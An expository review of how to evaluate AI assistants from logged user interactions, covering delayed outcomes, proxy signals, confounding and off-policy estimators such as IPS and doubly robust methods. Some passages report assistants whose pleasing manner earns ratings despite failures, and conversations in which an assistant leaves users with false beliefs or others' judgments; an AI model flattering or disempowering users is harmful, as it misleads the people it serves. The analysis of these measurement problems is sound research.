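# Learning from Delayed and Noisy Human Outcomes in Logged Assistant Interactions

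## What an assistant's log records and what it leaves out

The log of an AI chat or coding assistant records what users asked, what the model answered and how the users reacted. Companies use these logs to decide whether a new model is better than the old one, and some also train models on them directly. They most want to know whether the answers helped, but they often find out only days or weeks later, and only for some users. Those users also chose which model to ask and which of its answers to act on. Learning from such records draws on *off-policy evaluation* (estimating how well one model would have performed from data collected with another), methods for late and missing data, and causal inference.

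Almost all of these ideas predate language models. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain one of the central ideas using a survey in which some groups seldom reply. The solution is to estimate each group's chance of replying and give more weight to the few who do. The language of potential outcomes came from work on randomised experiments, going back to Jerzy Neyman's thesis of 1923, and medical trials established the practice of counting patients who never take the pill. Web companies later brought far more data. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, recall how Léon Bottou and colleagues randomised the positions of top advertisements on the Bing search engine so that they could use the logs to answer causal questions, and how Lihong Li and colleagues studied an algorithm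 that chose news stories for Yahoo's home page. From about 2017, machine translation researchers applied the same reasoning to logged translations, extending it to systems that produce text.

### One request, from prompt to day 30

If a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that misreads dates when the clocks change, the *context* is everything the model receives before it answers: the request, the files, any retrieved text and the conversation so far. An analyst may see very little of it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can export a record of each prompt to an employer's monitoring system. The record includes the prompt's length, but the text of prompts and responses is redacted unless someone turns on text logging. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes an editor extension that deliberately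 recorded even less: prompt length, suggestion length and time to a decision, with no code or prompt text.

Next, the developer chooses a model from a menu, or a *router*, a program that sends each request to one of several models, selects one for her. Logs usually record which model was used but seldom why. For example, she may keep the expensive model for bugs she has already failed to fix by hand. The selected model then produces its *output*, here a twelve-line patch. The other models aren't run on this request, so there is no record of what they would have written.

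She accepts the patch. This is *uptake*, the decision to act on an output, and how it is recorded depends on small choices by whoever built the logging. In its usage reports for Copilot, GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance but not the keystroke Ctrl+C, so two developers who do the same thing can leave different traces. The editor extension's log treated 30 seconds of inactivity as a rejection, so it could record a rejection while a developer was still reading. Claude Code's records include the source of each accept or reject decision. That source can be a configuration setting, so an "accept" does not necessarily mean that anyone looked at the output.

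Within minutes of receiving a patch, a user may edit it, complain, or move on to something else. These reactions are *proxy signals*, early and easily logged but often unreliable stand-ins for the result that matters. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the makers of the code editor Cursor turn user responses into training rewards. Their measures include whether an edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Most feedback arrives within an hour.

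That hour of data doesn't include the *outcome*, which is whether the date function still works 30 days later. If the outcome is recorded at all, it is in the code repository, and someone has to link it to the log. Claude Code can log the identifier of a commit (a saved change to the code) that the agent makes, but again only with detailed logging on. GitHub's per-user reports contain daily or 28-day totals, so nobody could use them to trace a broken function to a particular accepted suggestion.

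*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the connection. It links almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, from developers who opted in to public logging, to commits with a line-by-line record of who wrote what. About 59% of the code that agents produced was committed. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, but the paper does not treat this as an improvement because it could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. A commit is also only the starting point for observing the code's later outcome.

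*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked what happened to code after it was merged, using the code itself rather than assistants' logs. It followed about 649,000 lines that merged changes from human developers and agents had added to 215 open-source repositories. Among lines that someone later modified, the median time to modification was about 40 days, so a 30-day check would have missed more than half of those modifications. Only about 36% of the commits that changed agent code were bug fixes, and many of the others improved or extended it, so a modification doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad.

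So "still works later" needs a definition before anyone measures it, and the definition can matter more than the data. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) varies nine measurement choices, including what counts as a modification and how long to follow the code. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that code from the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner than human code. When the analyses allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 showed this, which is no more than shuffled labels produced.

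### Potential outcomes and the value of a policy

Once the definition is settled, row *i* of the log holds a context xᵢ, the model aᵢ that answered and, if it was recorded, an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the fix still works on day 30 and 0 if it does not. Two models, A and B, were available for the date bug, so it has two *potential outcomes*, Y(A) if model A handles the request and Y(B) if model B does. The developer used A, so the log can contain only Y(A). Dudík and colleagues treat each request as having a reward for every possible action, though the log contains only the reward for the action taken. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) applies the same framework to the dialogue logs of an assistant that must decide which question to ask a user next.

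No method recovers the missing entry for a single request. Averages are a more realistic target. A *policy* π is a rule that gives each option *a* a probability π(a | x) in context x; the options can be models or, at a finer grain, individual outputs. "Always use B" is a policy, and so is a router. The *logging policy*, written π₀, produced the data, and the *target policy* π is the one under consideration. Writing Y(π) for the outcome when π makes the choice, the quantity to estimate is

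V(π) = E[Y(π)] = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ].

The sum averages over the options π might pick for a request, and the expectation E averages over all the requests and users the policy would serve. For the policy "always use B", the formula reduces to E[Y(B)].

V(π) is a *value as assigned*, meaning it counts everyone the policy serves, including people who ignore its output. Trial statisticians do the same when they compare all the patients prescribed a drug with all those prescribed the alternative, whether or not they took it. An ignored patch therefore needs a score. A team might count it as a failure, or it might score what happened to the bug after the developer gave up on the assistant. These are different outcomes, but either works if the team scores both models the same way.

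Estimating V(π) from a log requires some knowledge of how the log was produced. The *propensity* π₀(a | x) is the probability that the logging policy chooses action a in context x. If a router sent long requests to B nine times in ten, the propensity of B for a long request is 0.9. An analyst who knows the propensities can correct for the over-representation of B, for example by weighting. If they weren't recorded, she has to estimate them. Athey and colleagues note that technology firms do not routinely record propensities, partly because their systems often draw an item at random without computing its probability. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) studied a live health coach but had to estimate the propensities afterwards with a fitted model, which it lists as a possible source of bias.

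Athey and colleagues propose a cheap solution to a related problem, estimating how a feature of a response, such as friendliness, affects users. Models generate text partly at random, so the same user could have received a different answer. Logging one such alternative, along with the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, makes it possible to estimate the effect even when unrecorded traits influence both what users like and which answers they could have received. This requires a second model call for each sampled exchange, which doubles that exchange's usage cost.

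*Overlap* requires π₀(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is, so that anything the target policy might do had some chance of appearing in the log. If the router never sent database questions to B, the log contains no evidence of how B handles them. A statistical model can extrapolate from B's other work, but more rows from the same router won't supply the missing evidence.

### Confounding, as a diagram

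The remaining condition is the one that user choice breaks. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, draw it as a graph with five nodes: the context, the user's hidden state U, the model, the output and the outcome. Arrows run from context and model to output, and from output to outcome. The context also points to the choice of model and to the outcome. U points to those same two places, the choice of model and the outcome, and that pair of arrows does the damage. There is no arrow from U to the output, because in a single exchange the model works only from the context it receives and has no other access to the person. (Over several turns this stops being true, since users steer.)

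A *confounder* is a trait that affects both which model or output gets used and the outcome. In coding, Jin and Syrgkanis give the difficulty of the repository and the developer's familiarity with it as examples. For chatbots, Athey and colleagues suppose that students with homework questions get more factual answers and also use the chatbot more. Factual answers will then correlate with engagement in the log, even though adding facts to replies about relationships might not increase engagement.

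Analysts can adjust for some confounders if they are logged. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes that model look worse than it is. If the router used only the logged context, an analyst can compare the models on queries with the same context, because the choice of model then carries no further information about Y(A) or Y(B). But a developer who chooses a model from a menu knows things that are not logged. It is an open question whether prompts and logged context are ever rich enough to make up for this, as Frauen and colleagues say of routing data.

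### Four gaps

If we add uptake to the diagram between output and outcome, with its own arrow from U, we can identify four places where a log falls short, which have different remedies.

**Late outcomes.** On day 12, the date function has no 30-day result yet, so treating it as a success or a failure would be wrong. The newest model always has the most rows without a 30-day result.

**Unrecorded outcomes.** The log misses other outcomes because the user closed the window, works in a private repository or doesn't fill in ratings. Baumann and colleagues show how much missing sessions could inflate the average. A language model gave the sessions in their data a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without being captured, and deserved a zero, the true mean would be 65.9; at 30% it would be 51.2.

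**User selection of outputs.** When a user rejects a patch, there is no code to inspect on day 30. Rejection is not random, and it depends partly on the user. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted and rejected suggestions differ significantly in the developer's and the project's past acceptance behaviour.

**Hidden traits behind model choice.** This is U again, at the point where the developer opens the menu.

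Waiting helps only with outcomes that arrive late. Assigning the model at random removes the arrow from U to model choice, and therefore the confounding, but people will still ignore some patches and leave no result for them. A larger log of the same kind narrows the error bars but does not remove the bias. Standard off-policy evaluation was built for a milder case in which, as Jin and Syrgkanis put it, logged outcomes are unconfounded given the context and the main worry is whether the logging policy tried the relevant actions.

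### Three questions about two models

Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts and half are novices. The success rates below count every user, whether or not they act on the output.

| | Share of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Novices | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row gives the true values, V(always A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and V(always B) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. B is better by ten points overall and for each kind of user, but A can still score higher in a log where users picked their own model.

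That bottom row concerns how good a model is for everyone. Estimating this requires outcomes from both people who used the output and people who ignored it. It also requires either random assignment or enough knowledge of the logging policy to correct for its tendency to choose some outputs more often than others.

The average outcome among users who would act on model *a*'s output is a different quantity, E[Y(a) | D(a) = 1], where D(a) is 1 if the user would act on the output. Estimating it requires a reliable record of which users acted. It can also mislead when comparing models, because the users who act on A's patches may differ from those who act on B's. If only experts are willing to use a model's output, their skill will make the model look better than it is.

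Measuring how well a model works for one kind of user requires a log that records which users are experts, or a close proxy for expertise. Without that column, a randomised experiment would recover the overall success rates of 60% and 70%, but not A's 40% success rate among novices. The health-coaching paper recommends reporting results for each type of user because a policy can raise the average while harming one group.

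## How well ratings, acceptances and edits track later success

The success rates of 60% for model A and 70% for model B were measured at day 30. A team that has to choose between the models this week has only proxy signals, such as thumbs ratings, accepted patches and complaints. It needs to know how often each signal appears when an output worked and how often it appears when the output failed. It also needs to know whether those rates are the same for A and B, because most problems start when they differ.

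### What each signal records

| Signal | Event in the log | Usual delay | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Click on a rating button | Seconds to minutes | Tone, flattery, how little effort the answer demanded |
| Reaction | "Thanks", "perfect", an emoji | Seconds to minutes | Politeness, habit |
| Acceptance | Keystroke or click that inserts the output | Seconds | A very short suggestion, an auto-approve setting, a plan to rewrite it |
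| Edit | Change to the inserted text or code | Minutes to hours | House style, a change of plan |
| Persistence | Lines still present at a later check | Hours to months | Code that nobody runs or reads |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Complaint or repeated request | Minutes | A vague first request, a demanding user |
| Return visit | New session by the same user | Days to weeks | An employer's subscription, a fix that broke overnight |

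How well a rating tracks later success depends a good deal on when the user gives it. A developer who clicks thumbs-up before running a fix for a date bug can only be rating how the fix looks. A thumbs-up after her tests pass is better evidence that the fix works, but the log may not show whether she clicked before or after testing.

Return visits are probably the hardest signal to interpret. Satisfied users come back, but so do users whose patch failed, and users whose problem is solved for good may have no reason to return. If a user doesn't edit the output, it may have been perfect, or the user may never have read it. Persistence is closest to the 30-day outcome because both are measured from the repository. But broken code can persist while nobody runs it, and code that someone changes wasn't necessarily broken.

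### The algebra of a noisy signal

Let p be the true success rate. The *sensitivity* is the share of successes that produce a positive signal, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of failures that produce one anyway. Adding up the two sources of positive signals gives

observed positive rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Suppose that every user leaves a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (in practice few do) and that the sensitivity is 0.9 for both models. If 30% of failures also get a thumbs-up, A scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66% and B scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%, so B's lead shrinks from ten points to six. When both models have the same error rates, the gap is multiplied by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.6, so B stays ahead as long as successes get a thumbs-up more often than failures do. But detecting the six-point gap takes about 2.6 times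 as many ratings as the team would need to detect the ten-point gap if it could see the outcomes directly.

Now suppose A has a more pleasing manner, so that half of its failures get a thumbs-up, against a fifth of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up rate, false-positive rate 0.3 for both | 66% | 72% |
| Thumbs-up rate, false-positive rate 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B | 74% | 69% |

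The worse model now wins by five points, and collecting more ratings would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. Even a moderate difference in manner can reverse the ranking. If B's false-positive rate is 0.2, A overtakes B once A's false-positive rate exceeds 0.375.

The thumbs in the bottom row still help separate each model's successful answers from its failures. Of A's answers with a thumbs-up, 73% succeeded, compared with 23% of those with a thumbs-down. For B the figures are 91% and 23%. An analyst who checked each model's ratings against its outcomes would find a strong relationship for both, but could still rank the two models wrongly by comparing their ratings.

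If the team knows both error rates, it can run the formula backwards:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For A this gives (0.74 − 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 60%, and for B (0.69 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 70%, which are the true success rates. The correction must use each model's own rates. If the team used 0.3 for both models instead of 0.5 and 0.2, it would get 73% and 65%, widening A's lead from 5 points to 8 when B is actually ahead by 10. Measuring the rates requires a sample of requests with both a thumb and a 30-day outcome, and a model released last week has no 30-day outcomes yet. The team would have to use rates from older models, which is safe only under the conditions for a valid surrogate.

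### Better work, lower ratings

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which ratings and quality diverged. They randomly assigned 297 workers to two versions of a writing tool, and each person wrote two professional briefs. For the first brief, one group had extra panels that made them specify their goal and break the task into parts before the AI drafted anything. The other group had an ordinary chat window beside a document. Neither group had the panels for the second brief.

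The panels improved the essays. A language model that graded them without seeing the formatting scored the panel group 0.09 points higher on the first brief, on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who read a random fifth of the essays, found a larger difference of 0.44 points, but they saw the formatted versions and may have partly rewarded the layout. Yet panel users rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a 5-point scale and said they felt less in control. A company choosing between the versions by helpfulness rating would therefore have dropped the panels, even though they led to better essays.

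I̶t would be unfair to call those ratings mistaken.

The panel group spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and reported a heavier mental load. The extra time and effort were real, but the group could not compare their essays with the ones they would have written without the panels. Kewenig and colleagues point to the same pattern in classrooms, where students learn more from active teaching but feel that they have learned less.

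Three days after the experiment, the researchers surveyed participants on what their essays had been about. About half responded, at almost identical rates in the two groups (49.1% and 49.7%). Among respondents, 65% of the panel group could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. The advantage remained when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, but the estimate was very imprecise, with the odds of recall between 1.1 and 9.5 times as high with the panels. Naming a topic also requires remembering very little of one's work.

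### Harm that users can and cannot see

Ratings can also be too high. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 exchanges with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automated classifier to flag conversations that could *disempower* the user, which they define as leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. One example is an assistant that writes a person's romantic messages for them to send unchanged.

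Conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead users to take on false beliefs, act against their values or adopt someone else's judgment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations with signs that one of these harms had actually happened, the thumbs-up rate was still above average where users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgment.

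Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because users in the second group of transcripts often expressed regret. Unlike a user who has come to believe something false, a user who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong. This is the clearest case here of ratings tracking a bad outcome, and the user had already seen that outcome. In the algebra, the false-positive rate is low for failures the user can see and high for those the user can't, such as the error in the date function before the clocks change.

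This evidence supports causal claims less well than a randomised experiment would. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, the classifier made mistakes, and there is no record of how the same people would have rated a different reply. The pattern did hold across subject areas. Severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations, so they would barely affect a comparison of two models' overall thumbs-up rates.

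### What makes people accept a suggestion

Acceptance has been used as a measure for longer, mostly in code completion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studied 168,000 suggestions that the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot made to 535 programmers. The log recorded the time, prompt, suggestion and action for each event. Programmers accepted a suggestion by pressing a key such as Tab and rejected it by continuing to type.

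The log didn't record what the programmer was doing between the events it captured. She might have been checking the suggestion, reading documentation or thinking about something else. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their own state at 1,096 suggestions. A model predicting acceptance was right 62% of the time with only the logged information and 84% of the time when it also had the labels. Much of what decides an acceptance therefore lies outside the suggestion and the surrounding code.

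There is still a good argument that acceptance tracks benefit, at least when the benefit is time. Every suggestion costs the programmer some time to check. If she accepts it she may need to edit it, and if she rejects it she writes the code herself. Mozannar and colleagues show that a suggestion isn't worth displaying if its chance of acceptance is below

P* = (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

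For example, if a suggestion appears instantly, takes 5 seconds to check and 20 to edit, and the code would take 60 seconds to write from scratch, the threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 20), or 12.5%. The argument depends on accepted code being quicker to edit than to write from scratch. A plausible patch that takes an afternoon to debug breaks that assumption, and its acceptance is logged long before the debugging is finished.

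A team can also raise its acceptance rate without improving the code its model suggests. The researchers designed a filter that hides suggestions the programmer would probably reject. On the logged data, the filter could hide a quarter of all suggestions, about 95% of which would have been rejected, and raise the acceptance rate by 7.2% with the same model. When they used acceptance as the reward for choosing which suggestions to show, this reward could favour fragments over complete pieces of code and lower the quality of what programmers saw.

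Outside programming, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared acceptances and likes with changes in wellbeing. In the study, 401 people wrote about things they were grateful for, an exercise meant to improve mood. Half had a co-writing assistant that offered to finish their sentences, and the rest had one that only asked questions, which they could rate as helpful or not.

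Among the 199 co-writers who saw at least one suggestion, those who accepted a larger share reported a better experience with the tool (a correlation of 0.22) and a weaker sense that the text was theirs (−0.43). Acceptance was not significantly correlated with changes in life satisfaction, mood, gratitude or moral elevation (the feeling of being moved by others' goodness). Likes were also correlated with a better experience (0.33), but not significantly with any of the four wellbeing measures.

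This does not prove that the signals are uninformative. Only 110 people rated any questions, and they liked about 87% of them, which leaves little variation to work with. The largest correlation between likes and wellbeing was 0.15, and with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3. The researchers measured wellbeing only straight after the writing, so the study has no delayed outcome.

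Questionnaire scores favored the assistant that did more for mood, even though individual acceptances and likes predicted nothing. Participants rated co-writing higher for experience and usability, and the balance of their positive and negative feelings also improved more with it. The two assistants did equally well on life satisfaction and gratitude. In the thumbs example, by contrast, the signal sorted individual answers well but ranked the models wrongly. Signals can work for individual responses but not for comparing assistants, or the reverse, so a team has to check the use it intends to rely on.

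### Believed speed and measured speed

Companies also ask users directly how much time an assistant saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested such estimates in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

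The developers recorded how long each task took, and those records contradicted their own estimates of AI's overall effect. They had no comparison to judge by, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI.

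The developers' forecasts were somewhat informative. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second experiment, TFD (2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers made these predictions before the coin flip. These are small differences in noisy data, but they suggest that developers may be better at predicting which tasks AI will help with than how much it will help.

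Self-reports remain much easier to collect than direct measurements. In a May 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt an effect of that size. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured performance directly. Participants all worked on speeding up a program that trains a model, and each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. This kind of comparison is useful to a team choosing between two options, but it takes up to a full working day from each participant.

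### Counting code

Code volume is another convenient signal, since every repository records it. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of researchers at Anthropic. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

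The gains from AI coding tools look smaller in later outcomes than in the amount of code written. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in released software. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites monitoring data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 their individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per merged change, which code volume doesn't measure, had all grown several times faster than those gains. There was no randomised comparison, so some of that growth may come from teams taking on different work.

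## Estimating a new model's value from an old model's log

Even a log with a 30-day outcome in every row can be misleading about a policy that nobody has run, because the logging policy sent tasks to the models in different proportions than the new policy would. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this by giving some rows more weight, predicting the outcomes that the log lacks, or both.

Suppose a router handled 1,000 coding tasks, sending each to model A with probability 0.8 and to model B with probability 0.2. A got 800 tasks, and 480 of its fixes still worked on day 30. B got 200 tasks, and 140 of its fixes still worked on day 30. The overall success rate in the log is 62%. The team wants to estimate the success rate under a target policy that sends 90% of tasks to B.

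### Weighting by propensity

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) multiplies each outcome by a weight, the probability of the logged choice under the target policy divided by its propensity:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ), and V̂(IPS) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ.

Each of A's tasks gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, and each of B's gets 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The estimate is (0.125 × 480 + 4.5 × 140) ÷ 1,000, or 69%. A weighted average of the two success rates, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 70%, gives the same result. The weights become useful when the router's probabilities differ from request to request, because each row then needs its own weight.

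To see why this works, fix a context x and average the weighted outcome over the logging policy's choices:

Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) ÷ π₀(a | x)] × E[Y(a) | x] = Σₐ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | x].

The propensities cancel, and averaging over contexts gives V(π). They cancel only if there is overlap, the propensities used are the true ones, and B's logged tasks in context x are typical of all tasks in that context. The last condition holds if the router used only the logged context.

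The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted rows end up deciding the answer. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

n(eff) = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ².

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 4,062.5, so the effective sample size is about 246. The 1,000 logged tasks are roughly as informative as 246 tasks run under the target policy. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the number of logged tasks. Here it is about 25%, so the estimate passes.

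### Dividing by the weights

Chance could easily have given B 220 tasks instead of 200. With the same success rates, IPS would then return 75%, which is higher than either model's success rate. It has counted an accident of allocation as extra success. The *self-normalised* version (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

V̂(SNIPS) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ.

This gives 69% again. Over many such logs, the standard error of the self-normalised estimate is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.9 for plain IPS, so the 95% interval runs from 63% to 75% instead of 59% to 79%. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) accepts this bias to reduce variance, because pairs of users whom the old system rarely showed to each other get extreme weights.

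Self-normalising can also hide a lack of overlap. If the target policy splits tasks evenly between B and a model C that never appears in the log, plain IPS returns 35%, as if C always failed. SNIPS returns 70%, as if C were as good as B. Neither estimate contains information about C. The lack of overlap shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here is about 0.5. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the problem gets worse when the estimate becomes a training objective, because a policy can raise its score by moving away from the logged data.

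An assistant's log usually spans several versions of the router, which can make the IPS and SNIPS estimates differ. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluated the final version of a tutoring system from records of all its earlier rounds, when it had set much easier exercises. IPS came out below the reference value because the early rows had tiny weights but still counted fully in its denominator. SNIPS came out above the reference value because it put nearly all its weight on the late rounds, where rewards were high.

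### Predicting the outcomes, and then correcting the predictions

The *direct method* avoids weights. It fits an outcome model q̂(x, a), which predicts the chance of success for each context and choice, and averages the predictions over what the target policy would do:

V̂(DM) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × q̂(xᵢ, a).

This method doesn't require propensities, but its predictions have to be accurate for the actions the target policy takes. Dudík and colleagues note that the fitting procedure doesn't take the target policy into account, so it may focus on cases that hardly matter for the estimate. In the example, the target policy mostly uses B, but 80% of the training rows come from A.

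Their *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged rows:

V̂(DR) = V̂(DM) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × (yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)).

Suppose the outcome model is right about A but predicts that B will succeed 80% of the time. The direct method then gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%. On B's 200 logged tasks, though, the model predicted 160 successes and there were only 140. Multiplying the shortfall of 20 by the weight of 4.5 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 9 percentage points, which brings the estimate back down to 69%.

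A correct outcome model also protects the doubly robust estimate against wrong propensities. If the propensities were wrongly logged as 0.9 and 0.1, B's weight would be 9 and the IPS estimate of the success rate would be 131%. The doubly robust estimate would stay at 69% whatever the weights are, because a correct outcome model has no average error to correct. If the outcome model were wrong as well, the doubly robust estimate would be 60%, nine points too low. The average weight with these propensities would be 1.89, which is another reason to check it. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) proposes further tests for wrongly logged propensities.

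Dudík and colleagues prove that the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average product of the outcome model's error and the propensity error. Suppose that for the policy "always use B", the outcome model is off by 5 points and the propensity by 10%. The direct method is then off by 5 points, IPS by 7 and the doubly robust estimator by half a point. The outcome model also reduces noise. With correct propensities and 1,000 tasks, the standard error for this policy is 5.5 points under IPS and 3.3 under the doubly robust estimator, even if the outcome model is off by 10 points for B.

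They tested this on nine public classification datasets, hiding all but one randomly chosen answer per example so they could compare each estimate with the truth. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had less error. The direct method had a much larger bias because its linear model was too simple for the data.

| Estimator | What must be right | How it usually goes wrong |
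|---|---|---|
| IPS | Propensities, overlap | A few rows with huge weights decide the answer |
| Self-normalised IPS | Propensities, overlap | Gaps in overlap pass unnoticed |
| Direct method | Outcome model, wherever the target policy goes | Precise but biased |
| Doubly robust | Either the propensities (with overlap) or the outcome model | Both wrong, or weights so large that the correction is mostly noise |

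### Why text breaks the weights

With two models to choose from, a weight of 4.5 is manageable. It's a different matter if the log comes from one model and the target policy is a new one that has never served anybody. The logged choice is then the text itself, and the probability of a text is a product over its tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time). So the weight is a product too:

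w = Πₜ π(tokenₜ | x, earlier tokens) ÷ π₀(tokenₜ | x, earlier tokens).

*VESPO* (2026), which deals with the same ratio in training, notes that the ratio's variance grows exponentially with the length of the text. As a rough illustration, suppose the ratio for each token typically differs from 1 by about 22%, independently of the others. The average squared ratio is then 1.05 per token, and the effective sample size for a log of n answers, each T tokens long, is about n ÷ 1.05ᵀ. For 20-token answers, that is 38% of the log. For 200-token answers, a log of a million has an effective sample size of about 58. In a conversation, each further turn adds more ratios to the product.

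Results on real models look about as bad. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, with Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy. The target policies were a larger Llama model, the same model with a different system prompt, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. The effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log for all three, so all would have failed the 1% rule. SNIPS ranked pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

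They also included a clone, the same model with the same prompt. Its weights should all have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26%. They had computed the probabilities by feeding the finished texts back through the models, and small differences in how a service splits or processes text distorted the results. Many commercial services don't provide probabilities. An analyst can instead train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones and convert its confidence into a ratio, but the classifier can also be wrong.

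Overlap can also fail completely. If the old model always wrote its single most likely answer, every other text had a propensity of zero, so a new model that words its answers differently has no overlap with the log.

### Cheaper weights and what they assume

The crudest remedy is *clipping*, or capping the weights. In the worked example, a cap of 3 would give 48% under plain IPS and 68.6% after self-normalising. Both estimates are too low, because clipping gives B less weight and moves the estimate back towards the logging policy's value. The cap would raise the effective sample size only from 246 to 270.

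More elaborate smoothing did no better on text. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights until the effective sample size rose above 80%, but the estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. The old model had rarely written the kind of answer that the new ones typically give, and smoothing can't supply those answers. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, and raising it by smoothing gives little reason to trust the estimate more.

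**Whole models or prompts.** Where possible, it is better to treat the choice of model as the action and ignore the probability of the text, as the worked example does. The router chooses the model before the output is written, so the weight can be computed from the router's propensity alone without adding bias. But this requires every candidate to have already served some users.

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats the prompt given to a fixed model as the action. Because there are 1,000 candidate prompts, most have few logged rows, and the weights become large again.

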